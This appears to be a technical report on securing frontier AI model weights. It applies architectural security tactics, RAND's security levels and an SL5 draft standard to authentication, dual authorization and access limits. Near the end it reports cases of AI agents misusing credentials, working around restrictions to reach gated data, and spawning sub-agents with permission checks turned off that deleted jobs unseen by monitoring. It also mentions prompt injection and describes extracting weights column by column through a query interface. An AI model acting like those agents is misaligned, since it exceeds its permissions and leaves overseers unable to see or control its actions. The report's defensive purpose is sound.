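# Applying architectural security tactics to the storage and transfer of frontier model weights

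## Model weights, security tactics and the attackers to plan for

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers that training sets. A large language model produces text by running its input through many billions of these numbers, and nearly everything it can do depends on their values. Weight security is the part of computer security that aims to stop people from copying weights without permission. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable of their time, because developers spend heavily to train them and anyone with a copy can run them cheaply.

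Security tactics are standard design decisions that software architects use to deal with attacks, such as authenticating users, limiting access and encrypting data. The published list of tactics dates from 2003, long before frontier models existed. Applying it to model weights means checking which tactics still work when the protected object is a file terabytes in size that hundreds of machines read all day.

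### Weights and where their copies lie

Thiergart (2025) described weights as "massive matrices" in *Security*, a conference talk on data centers. These are very large grids of numbers, called parameters. The example from here on is a model with one trillion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, its weights fill 2 terabytes (TB). Rounding each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, reduces this to 0.5 TB, usually with a small loss of quality. Either version fits on a portable drive.

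*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the study on which most later work builds, gives two reasons to guard the weights more closely than the training data or source code. First, the weights concentrate the data, algorithms and computing power that went into the model. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (word fragments) once the model exists. Second, a thief who has the weights needs only hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, and may be able to work out that layout from the weights. Thiergart adds that anyone who holds the weights can remove the safety training that the developer put in before release.

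The other reason is that weights are easier to defend than the alternatives. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, which many people need to know to do their jobs, but nobody can memorize 2 TB of weights. Most people who use the weights don't need to read the whole file, so a company can give them a narrow interface instead.

Leaks have happened all the same. RAND counts at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that leaked beyond recall, and cites press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both files escaped through outsiders to whom the developer had given a copy: researchers in Meta's case, an early customer in Mistral's. So the number of copies, and who holds them, matters at least as much as the strength of any one lock. For the example model the copies lie in six kinds of place:

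- Checkpoints, the copies that a training cluster saves at intervals so that a crash does not waste months of work. A checkpoint that can restart training also holds the optimizer's working numbers. With the common Adam optimizer these add roughly 12 bytes per parameter, which makes each full checkpoint about 14 TB. A thief who only wants to run the model can ignore the extra 12.
- The weight store, where the company keeps finished versions and from which other systems fetch them.
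- Research copies, which staff fine-tune, compress or take apart to see how the model works. As late as 2025, according to Thiergart, some of these still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops.
- Inference sites, the data centers where the model answers users. On chips with 192 GB of memory, the weights of one running copy fill eleven chips at 2 bytes per parameter and three at 4 bits. A busy service runs many such sets at once.
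- Partners' clouds, where another company offers the model to its own customers on machines that the developer does not administer.
- Release files, the packages that carry a finished model to inference sites, to customers who run it on their own premises, or to the public. Once the developer has published the weights openly, there is no longer any point in guarding particular copies.

RAND groups the settings where weights are stored or used slightly differently, into training, research, internal deployment, public service through an interface, and deployment on a customer's premises. Having a complete list matters more than how it is grouped, because an attacker could steal the weights from a forgotten copy.

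### Tactics, patterns and controls

*Security and Survivability Reasoning Frameworks and Architectural Design Tactics* (Ellison, Moore and colleagues, 2004) defines a tactic as a change to a system's architecture that improves the system's response to some threat, on some stated measure. Inserting a firewall or encrypting data is a tactic, but locking the room that holds the sensitive information is not, because the lock doesn't change the architecture. Guards, shielded rooms and background checks therefore don't count as tactics, even though they provide much of a weight file's protection against a determined state.

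A pattern is larger than a tactic. It combines several decisions into a reusable solution to a recurring problem, and describes when the solution fits and what its drawbacks are. For example, a gateway in front of the weight store is a simple pattern made of four tactics: authenticating the caller, checking the caller's permissions, encrypting the connection and writing a log entry. The difference affects how researchers find patterns and tactics in existing code. *SecPatRec*, the tool that *A Hybrid Approach for Automated Security Pattern Recovery* (2026) introduces, must identify which piece of code plays which role in a pattern and how the pieces interact. Earlier tools used keyword searches to find tactics and did not attempt that mapping.

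A control is something a standard requires an organization to achieve or do. The best-known collection is NIST SP 800-53, the US government's list of security and privacy controls, which covers staff screening, building access and purchasing as well as software. An architect may pick one or more tactics to satisfy a control, but some controls, such as screening employees before hiring them, involve no tactic.

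Ellison and colleagues also note that design decisions made for reasons other than security can open new opportunities for attack. A central data store gives an attacker a single machine to overwhelm, while distributed stores depend on the network that keeps them synchronized. An AI company faces this choice whenever it adds an inference site. More sites mean faster answers and better protection against outages, but each is another place from which someone can steal the 2 TB of weights.

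### The tactic catalogue

The catalogue of security tactics comes from the textbook *Software Architecture in Practice, 4th Edition* (Bass, Clements and Kazman, 2021), which describes security as a system's ability to keep unauthorized parties away from data while still serving authorized ones. Serving authorized parties is the difficult part for weights, because a company could make its file almost perfectly safe by keeping it on a disconnected disk, but would then have no product.

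The current form of the catalogue has four groups.

| Group | Tactic | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Detect intrusion | Compares traffic and requests with known attacks or with the system's normal behavior |
| Detect | Detect service denial | Recognizes floods of traffic meant to overwhelm the system |
| Detect | Verify message integrity | Uses checksums or hashes to reveal changes to messages and files |
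| Detect | Detect message delivery anomalies | Spots odd delays or connections that suggest someone is intercepting traffic |
| Resist | Identify actors | Establishes where each request comes from |
| Resist | Authenticate actors | Checks that an actor (a person, machine or program) is who or what it claims to be |
| Resist | Authorize actors | Gives an authenticated actor only the data and operations its role permits |
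| Resist | Limit access | Reduces the routes by which anyone can reach a resource |
| Resist | Limit exposure | Reduces what an attacker gains from a single successful break-in |
| Resist | Encrypt data | Makes stored or moving data unreadable without a key |
| Resist | Separate entities | Keeps sensitive parts on different machines or networks, or fully disconnected |
| Resist | Validate input | Rejects or cleans incoming data that could carry an attack |
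| Resist | Change credential settings | Forces users to replace default passwords and renew old ones |
| React | Revoke access | Withdraws permissions during a suspected attack, even from legitimate users |
| React | Restrict login | Blocks an account or machine after repeated failed attempts |
| React | Inform actors | Alerts the operators and other systems that need to respond |
| Recover | Restore | Returns data and services to a correct state |
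| Recover | Audit | Keeps a record of actions from which investigators can trace an attacker |
| Recover | Nonrepudiation | Preserves proof of who sent and received a message, so that neither can deny it |

The list was shorter in the 2003 edition, where Bass, Clements and Kazman put security tactics into three groups: resisting, detecting and recovering from attacks. They compared these to a lock on the door, a motion sensor in the house and an insurance policy. Detection meant an intrusion detection system, which compares network traffic with patterns of past attacks or with a baseline of the network's own behavior. It can filter traffic by payload size and destination address, among other things, and both are useful against weight theft because the thief must send 2 TB to some address. Recovery meant restoring the system to a correct state and identifying the attacker from an audit trail.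 Bass and his coauthors warned that attackers often target the audit trail too.

The insurance comparison fits weights badly. Insurance pays to replace what a burglar took, but the owner of stolen weights still has the file. The theft ends the file's secrecy, which a backup cannot restore.

In *Revising a security tactics hierarchy through decomposition, reclassification, and derivation*, Ryoo, Laplante and Kazman (2012) tried to make the catalogue less dependent on its authors' experience. They derived new tactics from existing ones, broke known patterns down into their component tactics, and identified tactics that earlier writers had mislabeled as patterns. They judged the result complete enough for practical use. The third edition of the textbook, published the same year, included a fourth group, reaction, for what a system does while an attack is under way.

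Two years later, Fernandez, Astudillo and García Pedraza (2014) disagreed in *Revisiting architectural tactics for security*. From a security research perspective, they found that some tactics were really principles or policies, some were unnecessary, and others did not cover the functions a secure system needs. "Limit exposure" is a plausible example of a principle. It is sound advice, but it leaves an architect unsure whether to cut the number of weight copies, split the file between machines or shrink the research team. Fernandez and colleagues proposed a refined set and concluded that tactics and patterns work together, with patterns used to realize tactics.

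There is no standard way to group security tactics. *A Novel Approach to Identify Security Controls in Source Code* (2023), for instance, puts audit trails and restoration under reaction, alongside blocking and isolating. The choice of heading matters little, as long as the headings aren't treated as a complete list of what can go wrong.

Fernandez and Astudillo (2012) raise a more serious objection in an earlier paper, *Should we use tactics or patterns to build secure systems?* They argue that nobody can secure a system by adding tactics to its parts one at a time, because security is a global property and modules that are each secure may be insecure in combination. They also criticize work that uses tactics for taking the requirements as given and ignoring threats. Their method starts from what users do with the system, lists the ways an attacker could abuse each action, and checks that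 a pattern addresses each threat.

Fernandez and Astudillo offer reasoning for this but no comparison of systems built in the two ways, and the method they recommend is their own. For weights, though, the argument is persuasive. Suppose a company encrypts its weight store, authenticates every reader and logs every request, but leaves one research copy unencrypted on a laptop. A thief can get the weights by taking the laptop, even if every tactic at the store works as intended. RAND likewise concludes that an attacker can steal the weights from an otherwise comprehensively defended system if a less secure copy exists. The catalogue is still useful, and Fernandez and Astudillo themselves allow that tactics are a good notation for recording design decisions. But an architect has to apply it to every copy, with a particular attacker in mind.

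A well-chosen tactic can also fail because it is implemented badly. *A Catalog of Security Architecture Weaknesses* (Santos, Tarrit and Mirakhorli) reviewed 727 entries in a public list of software weaknesses, found 224 that originate in the architecture, and sorted these by tactic and type of error. In 45, the architect had left out a tactic the system needed, as when a program stores sensitive data without encryption. In 36, the architect had chosen badly, for example by running the login check on the user's own machine, where an attacker can remove it. The remaining 143, almost two thirds, were faults in implementing a sound decision. Authorizing actors had the most entries, with 60, followed by validating inputs with 39 and encrypting data with 38. These figures count kinds of weakness, not how often attackers exploit them, but they suggest that checking that each tactic is present is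 not enough.

### Writing a requirement as a scenario

"The weights must be secure" is too vague a requirement to design for or test. Architects make such requirements precise by writing them as quality-attribute scenarios, which have six parts. Ellison and colleagues give the example of a flood of traffic from many computers at once. The flood is the stimulus, the computers that send it are the source, normal operation is the environment, and the system under attack is the artifact. The response is that the system keeps running, and the response measure is that it answers as quickly as usual. This scenario is general enough to suit any system. The architect makes it concrete by adding details, such as how many messages to expect.

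Here is a concrete scenario for the example model, with illustrative figures:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | An engineer with a valid account, acting alone, whom a competitor is paying |
| Stimulus | The engineer starts copying the weight file to a machine outside the weight store |
| Artifact | The 2 TB file of the current model in the weight store |
| Environment | Normal operation, while inference sites are loading the same file for legitimate reasons |
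| Response | The store cuts the connection, suspends the account, records the attempt and alerts two custodians (people with authority over operations on weights) |
| Response measure | Less than 20 GB, or 1% of the file, gets out; the alert arrives within one minute |

The last row matters most. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, the whole file takes about 27 minutes to copy, but the first 20 GB take only 16 seconds. If a custodian reads the alert after a minute and then disconnects the link, 75 GB have already been copied, so the store has to cut the connection automatically. Those 20 GB are 1% of the full file but 4% of the 4-bit version, which takes less than seven minutes to copy completely. A percentage limit based on the larger file is therefore too loose for the smaller one.

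The environment row is easy to neglect, but it affects how hard theft is to detect. Inference sites fetch the same 2 TB whenever they start new machines, so the store has to distinguish an attacker's bulk transfer from a legitimate one. If nobody else were reading the file, any large transfer would be suspicious and detection would be trivial.

We can calculate how much data would escape in a given time, but not whether the engineer could talk a colleague into approving the transfer. Ellison and colleagues would like a function for every scenario that predicts the response measure from the architecture. Such functions exist for performance, where scheduling theory can predict delays, but they concede that security has too few. They also explain why the methods of reliability engineering cannot be applied directly to security. Reliability analysis often assumes that faults occur independently,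 whereas an attacker may disable a service and its recovery mechanism together, and nobody can give a mean time to failure for an act that depends on someone's motives.

Ellison and colleagues list the attributes that matter for the source of an attack: resources, time, tools, willingness to take risks, access and objectives. A determined employee and a foreign intelligence agency differ on all six, and a design that stops one may do little against the other. A weight scenario needs an agreed set of attackers to put in the first row.

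### RAND's attackers and security levels

In 2024, RAND defined five classes of attack, called operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5), by the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. It matches each class to a security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a system needs to stop that class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions unchanged and extends the scheme to research know-how. It renames the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from the new levels, but the older names are still more common.

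| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack tools, no access |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure and no access; or an insider's existing access |
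| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers such as legal cover and interception |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

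The attacker's budget grows tenfold from SL1 to SL2, a hundredfold to SL3, tenfold to SL4 and a hundredfold to SL5. The leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations get the priority that defines OC5. RAND is also more cautious in describing the top level. It says systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

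The engineer in the scenario belongs to OC3, which groups insiders with criminal gangs because defending against either costs about the same, though the defenses only partly overlap. A company at SL2 therefore has no assurance against its own staff, and RAND names insiders as one of the biggest risks at that level.

For each level, RAND describes a benchmark, a set of measures that a system at that level would roughly have. At SL1, a company gets most of its protection from standard products and reputable cloud providers. SL2 keeps weights exclusively on servers, which rules out a research copy on a laptop. SL3 requires people to work with the weights through an interface that hinders copying, and requires more than one person to approve sensitive operations. SL4 relies on hardware instead of software for the most critical protections, including a limit on how fast data can leave. SL5 puts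 the weights on a completely isolated network, except for those in production use. The number of independent layers of defense rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5.

These benchmarks rest on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and asked them to rate how feasible each of 38 attack methods is for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND then added a defense against each method to the benchmark for the lowest level at which the method scored above 1. Not every expert gave numbers, so the published scores are what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, and others thought no system could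 seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A company can therefore be fairly confident in the protection it gets from meeting the SL2 benchmark, but less so at SL4, where the benchmark is the best available guess.

A second reason for caution is that RAND measured attackers in people and dollars, and AI tools change how much skill a given sum buys. In May 2025, Thiergart cited someone who had used OpenAI's o3 to find an unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel. If a lone attacker with $10,000 can now buy software that works like a team of professionals, the line between OC2 and OC3 has moved, and a design that was adequate for SL2 in 2024 may no longer be.

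### The SL5 draft standard

RAND's benchmarks are short lists, and a builder needs more detail. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the highest level, SL5. Version 0.1 was published in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started work a year earlier. The group's technical track has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to, but it does not demand that they adopt it today.

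Thiergart and colleagues wrote the control specifications as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, setting down only what SL5 adds to or changes in that standard. This saves work for high-security organizations, which already use the NIST list. The additions are also useful here because they mark where experts have concluded that ordinary high-security practice does not protect frontier weights well enough. One addition is the weight enclave, an isolated part of the network that holds the only systems able to read the weights. The rules for constructing buildings have no direct equivalent in NIST SP 800-53. The drafters adapted them from US intelligence standards for rooms that hold secret material.

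If the draft omits a control, ordinary practice may or may not be enough. Version 0.1 concentrates on requirements with long lead times, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, which a company cannot improvise later. It has specifications for ten of the twenty control families in NIST SP 800-53. The ten it leaves out include auditing, incident response and contingency planning, which closely match the react and recover groups of the tactic catalogue. According to the draft, most controls from existing high-security baselines remain necessary, and later versions will map them.

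The draft's scope differs from RAND's in other ways. RAND considered only the theft of weights. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect research software and the model's inputs and outputs, and to guard against sabotage as well as copying. They treat a misaligned AI model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider, although this version has no measures specific to it. They write for a company that is close to automating its own AI research and earns more from using its model internally than from selling access, so their isolated network supports development, training and internal use. Of the example's six kinds of copy, those at public inference sites and in partners' clouds do not obviously fit in that network. In 2025, Thiergart had listed as an open problem whether a company could keep serving a model at SL5 at all.

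### Three verdicts

Each tactic in the catalogue, judged against these attackers, gets one of three verdicts on how far it meets a need. A tactic carries over if an architect can apply it to weights much as to any other sensitive data. Changing credential settings is one example, because a default password is as dangerous on a weight server as on a payroll server, and the remedy is the same. A tactic carries over with changes if its purpose still applies but its usual mechanism fails because of the file's size, its constant use or the attacker's strength. For example, ordinary encryption works for a checkpoint on a disk, but a model that answers questions day and night must have its weights in readable form inside the chips, so the architect has to find a way to extend the protection into the hardware.

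The verdict is "missing" where weights need a protection that no tactic in the catalogue provides. Some gaps exist because the definition of a tactic excludes measures such as locking the server room and vetting whoever holds the key. Others come from ways of copying a model that there was no reason to consider in 2003, when the catalogue was written. In distillation, for example, a customer trains a second model on the first model's answers, reproducing some of its abilities without access to the weights.

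A tactic may work better for some copies of the weights than for others. Separating entities is straightforward for an old checkpoint, which a company can keep on a disconnected machine. This is much harder at an inference site, where the copy is useful only because strangers can send it questions.

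## Controlling who and what can read the weights

Every inference site must serve outside users without letting them read the model's weights. This requires four tactics from the catalogue's resist group, applied in order: identify actors, authenticate actors, authorize actors and limit access. A mistake in an early step carries through to the later ones. For example, if six people share an engineer's account, a rule that only that engineer may read the weights lets all six read them.

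### Identifying and authenticating people

Identification is mostly bookkeeping, in which each person, machine, program and AI agent gets its own name. Nobody should work through a shared account such as "research-admin". If the weight store suspends a team's shared account during a suspicious transfer, it locks out the whole team instead of one engineer, and the log can't show which member started the transfer. The tactic also works for weights, although the list of names is long because the jobs on a cluster far outnumber the staff.

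*A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (Mattukat and Lichter, 2026) describes 14 ways for people to prove who they are, sorted by whether the proof is something the person is, knows or has. For network access to weights, the best proof is something the person has, because people type passwords into fake login pages and the paper advises against using fingerprints or faces to log in to remote systems.

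A hardware security key is a small device that holds a private key, a secret number that never leaves the device. At login, the server sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the server checks the signature against the matching public key it stored at enrollment. The signature also covers the web address open in the browser. If an attacker lures an engineer to a copy of the login page, the address is wrong and the real server rejects the signature. Hardware tokens that display one-time codes are weaker, though Mattukat and Lichter also count them as phishing-resistant. An engineer can type such a code into a fake page, and the attacker then has perhaps half a minute to enter it on the real one.

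A hardware key protects only the login. Afterwards the laptop holds a session token, a string of characters that lets the engineer keep working without touching the key for each request. Malicious software on the laptop can copy the token and send it to an attacker, who can then use it without the key. To limit the use of a stolen token, the company can set the weight store to accept only laptops that the company manages, each with its own private key in a chip. The store can also reject requests from outside approved network locations, which makes the token useless on the attacker's own machines, and end the session after a short time. Anthropic lists all of these measures in its *Risk Report: February 2026*, and requires holders of privileged cloud accounts to authenticate again every hour.

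Copying the example model over a 10-gigabit link takes 27 minutes, so a thief could copy it twice in a one-hour session. Expiry may not interrupt a transfer, because a storage system that checks the credential only at the start will let a download begun in the 59th minute finish. One remedy is to serve the file in 2,000 pieces of 1 GB and check the credential for each piece. Short sessions won't stop someone who is ready to copy the file at once, but they are still worth having because they stop an attacker from using today's token next month.

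An attacker who controls an engineer's approved laptop, on the office network and during a valid session, passes all of these checks, as does an engineer paid by a competitor. Against outsiders, though, the tactic of authenticating people applies to weights without special changes.

### Giving each job its own identity

Machines read the weights far more often than people do. Suppose a service runs 2,000 copies of the example model and each restarts once a day. A machine then fetches the weights every 43 seconds on average, while staff may need to open the file a few times a month. Nobody can touch a hardware key for each of those machine reads, so the jobs have to authenticate themselves.

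Published guidance covers access by programs less thoroughly than access by people. Mattukat and Lichter restrict their catalogue to human users because they have not yet found consistent patterns for anything else. Engineers do have working methods, such as SPIFFE, an open standard for naming and certifying programs, but architects have no set of compared patterns to consult as they do for human logins.

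The older method is to put a long-lived password or token in the job's configuration file. It works for years and often from anywhere, and copies of it pile up in code repositories, backups and chat messages. The alternative is an identity that lasts only as long as the job:

1. An engineer registers a type of job. The entry names the program by its hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program), the machines on which it may run and the model version it may read.
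2. The cluster's scheduler starts the job on one of those machines.
3. An identity service checks which program has started and where. At higher security levels this check includes attestation, signed evidence from a chip of its identity and of the software it is running.
4. The job creates a fresh private key in memory. The identity service signs a certificate that ties the matching public key to a name such as "inference, model 7, site B" for the next hour.
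5. The job connects to the weight store. Each end proves that it holds its private key, and the store checks the certificate's signature and expiry date and whether that name may read that model version.
6. The identity service renews the certificate for as long as the job still passes the check. When the job stops, its key disappears with it.

Nobody has to give the job a secret in advance, because the platform that started it confirms its identity. A thief who finds an old certificate in a backup cannot use it.

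However, this method creates new targets. Anyone who can make the identity service sign a false certificate can pose as any job, so that service needs as much protection as the weight store. A person who is allowed to run arbitrary code under the name "inference, model 7" can read model 7 through that job, even if the store's rules deny that person direct access to the file. A list of who can read the weights therefore has to include everyone who can launch or alter a job that reads them.

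The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues bans interactive coding in weight enclaves. Every program must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs there, so an engineer cannot open a session next to the weights and type commands. The draft also requires accelerators, the chips that perform the model's computations, to authenticate one another before exchanging data, without relying on the host computer to verify their identities. Authentication keeps the same purpose when applied to jobs, but the proof has to come from the platform and the hardware.

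### Permission to query and permission to read

An ordinary file system authorizes people to read, write or delete a file. That is too coarse for weights, because it offers no way to use a model without reading its file. The example company might divide the permissions like this:

| Permission | Who needs it | What a thief gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Customers, most staff, vendors' contractors | Answers, until the company withdraws the permission |
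| Start an approved job | Engineers who run training and inference | A run of code that other people have checked |
| Run new code on the weights | Researchers who fine-tune or study the model | Possibly the whole file, if the code can send data out |
| Read the file | The jobs themselves, and custodians during rare repairs | A permanent copy |
| Change these permissions | Custodians | Any of the above |

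The third row causes the most trouble because what looks like a research permission amounts to permission to read the file, unless another control stops the code from passing the weights on.

Programs query a model through an application programming interface (API), and permission to do so usually takes the form of an API key, a string sent with each request to identify the account. Anyone who has the key can use it, and customers give their keys to many other products. In October 2026, *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a breach at the OpenCode Console might have exposed the keys of people who use those three companies' models. A thief with a key can run up the customer's bill and read the model's answers, but should not be able to obtain any weights, because the customer's account has no permission to read them.

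Anthropic had a more serious case in April 2026, involving contractors hired by the outside vendors that collect human feedback on its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few of these contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. This access was possible for several weeks. For about two of them, it included Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic confirmed the problem after an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took weights or customer data. A blog commentary on the company's disclosure, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the flaw was in a data collection platform and that the contractors'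 requests ran through the vendor environment, not the production API.

By Anthropic's account, the contractors could query the models but could not read the weights. Authorization failed for querying, because one key opened models for which the contractors had no task. A separate key for each vendor and task, valid only for the models in that task, would have limited the damage. Ninety minutes is a quick response to a stolen query permission, which is useless once the company cancels the key. But if the key had also carried permission to read, the contractors, who had weeks, could have copied the example model in 27 minutes.

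The press reported a break-in the same month that may be the same one. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), an unnamed source said a handful of people in a private online forum had used Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE (2026) and Fortune (2026) reported that the group got in through a member who worked for a third-party contractor. Anthropic told reporters that it had no indication of activity beyond the vendor's environment.

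Separating the two permissions does not prevent distillation. RAND treats the misuse of legitimate APIs as a separate problem and excludes it from its study. The tactic of authorizing actors applies to weights with some changes, the first of which is this separation.

### Requiring two people

The second change is to require two authorized people to approve any operation that could do serious damage, such as exporting the weights file, changing who may read it or releasing its decryption key. This control, called dual authorization, is in NIST SP 800-53 but not in the tactic catalogue, where authorization applies to one actor at a time.

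Thiergart and colleagues recommend dual authorization especially for operations on the models that SL5 covers and on the cryptographic keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two approvers must be a custodian at SenL-5, the highest of the draft's five sensitivity levels for staff positions. They consider the second approval particularly important because private companies have limited ability to vet staff against sophisticated adversaries. The draft allows companies to enforce the rule either by splitting a key or by building the approvals into software.

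A split key gives each custodian a share that is useless alone. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. To let any two of ten custodians recover a key, the system treats the key as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, picks a random slope, and gives each custodian a different point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one custodian learns nothing about the key. In practice, the arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, which makes this exactly true. The protection doesn't depend on software enforcing a rule. Its weak point is the machine on which two custodians combine their shares, because the full key then exists in one place, and whoever controls that machine can keep it and use it later without a second person.

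In an approval workflow, a service holds the key. One person files a request, a second approves it, and the service then issues a credential for that operation alone. This is more convenient and leaves a record of what each person agreed to. However, an administrator of the service may be able to bypass the approval, and the service may show the approver a reassuring description but run a different command. The approval should therefore be a signature from the approver's own hardware key that covers the exact file, destination and time window.

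Neither method can cover the reads that jobs make every 43 seconds. Two people can instead approve the rule that governs those reads, which specifies which program, on which machines, may fetch which version, and approve any later change to it. NIST warns organizations to consider the risk of dual authorization where safety requires an immediate response. For weights, it is sensible to require two people to grant access but only one to cut it off.

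How much a second person helps depends on how many people can play that part. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of gaining control of any given custodian, by bribery, threats or a hacked account, and that each custodian's fate is independent of the others'. The 1% is only an illustration. The chance that the attacker gains at least one of n custodians is

1 − 0.99^n

and the chance of gaining at least two is

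1 − 0.99^n − n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1)

With 50 custodians, the attacker has a 39% chance of compromising at least one and a 9% chance of compromising at least two. With 10 custodians, the figures are 10% and 0.4%. Dual authorization helps in both cases, but far more in the smaller group. Cutting the number of custodians from 50 to 10 reduces the risk of a compromised pair by a factor of about 21, because the number of possible pairs falls from 1,225 to 45.

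The draft's rule is weaker than one requiring two custodians, because only one approver has to be at SenL-5. Suppose 10 custodians and 40 other employees can approve, each with the same 1% risk. An attacker who needs one custodian and any second approver has a 3.5% chance of succeeding each year, about eight times the chance if both approvers had to be custodians. Reserving the second approval for custodians as well would remove that difference, but would require keeping two of them available.

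All these figures depend on independence, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Each row of the following table after the first changes one thing in the calculation for an attacker who needs two custodians:

| Assumption | 10 custodians | 50 custodians |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks, over one year | 0.4% | 9% |
| An added 1% yearly chance of one software flaw that exposes everyone | 1.4% | 10% |
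| A lone compromised custodian has a 10% chance of recruiting a colleague | 1.3% | 12% |
| Independent risks, but compromises go unnoticed for five years | 8% | 71% |

The second row describes custodians who use the same laptop model, password manager or approval service. One flaw in the shared product or service lets an attacker compromise every custodian at once, and the risk cannot fall below 1% however few custodians there are. Giving the two approvers devices with different operating systems would help more than removing custodians. The third row covers collusion, which NIST suggests making harder by rotating approval duties. Random assignment is better still, because a corrupt custodian who cannot choose the second approver has to risk asking an honest one. The last row covers compromises that build up over time. A custodian whom an attacker recruited three years ago is still a threat,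 so after five years a company with ten custodians that never catches anyone faces nearly the same risk as a company with fifty custodians faces in one year.

### Limiting the routes to the weights

Appointing fewer custodians is a cheap way to limit access, but staffing needs set a minimum. Keeping two on duty around the clock in three shifts takes six people, and holidays and illness bring the number closer to ten. The rest of the tactic is limiting the routes to the weights. Besides the weight store's normal interface, there may be a storage administrator's console, backup software that reads every disk, a debugging port on the inference servers and an emergency account unused since installation. Each of these can provide access to the weights file while bypassing the rules on who may read it.

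Administrators secure an ordinary server by closing access routes that nobody uses, but researchers use some of the most dangerous routes to model weights every day, especially the command line from which they run experiments. The copy-resistant interface in RAND's SL3 benchmark replaces that command line. A researcher sends a named operation, such as fine-tuning model 7 on a given dataset, and receives the result while the weights stay where they are.

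How well this works depends on which operations the interface offers. Suppose researchers can feed any list of numbers into one layer and see the output. Much of a layer is a grid of weights that multiplies its input. If the input is a 1 followed by zeros, the output is the first column of the grid. Moving the 1 to the second place gives the second column, and after 10,000 requests a researcher has every number in a grid with 10,000 columns. Each request looks like a normal experiment, but the outputs add up to as much data as the grid, so a cap on the total data returned to each person protects the weights even when nobody has foreseen this trick.

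The tactic of limiting access applies to model weights with changes, because the architect has to replace a useful route to the weights with a narrower interface instead of just closing the route. The replacement slows researchers down, and the less the interface can do, the more often someone will ask for an exception.

### AI agents that hold credentials

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands and using other programs. An agent that works for an engineer often uses the engineer's credentials, which defeats the identification step because the log records the agent's actions under the engineer's name. The agent can also reach whatever the engineer can, including systems unrelated to the task. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page or data file that the agent reads may be able to use all of that access.

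Agents also misuse credentials without an attacker's help. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had, on very rare occasions, used credentials in ways the user had not intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) includes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. The company found minimal real-world impact. An instruction not to use a credential is therefore not an access control, and an agent that must not read the weights needs an identity without permission to read them.

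Access is harder to control when employees delegate work to AI agents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone, since monitoring had recorded neither the employee's AI use nor the additional agents. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this.

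The method for jobs also works for agents. Each agent gets its own short-lived identity with permissions for one task, and any agent it starts gets the same permissions or fewer. The SL5 draft also puts experiments that AI models write and run on confined machines outside the weight enclaves. For dual authorization, every approval should require a physical touch on the hardware key, so that an agent working in a custodian's session can't click "approve" itself. A company also shouldn't count two agents as two people, because if they run on the same model, input that misleads one will probably mislead the other. This is an extreme form of the shared-software problem.

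### What an authorized reader does next

All four tactics control who may read the weights, and none has any effect once the store has delivered the file. NIST's separate control on information flow, which Thiergart and colleagues include in the SL5 draft, governs "where information can travel" rather than who may access it. An inference server passes every check because it needs the weights to do its job. If an attacker has altered one library in the server's approved program, the store will deliver 2 TB of weights to the attacker under a valid certificate.

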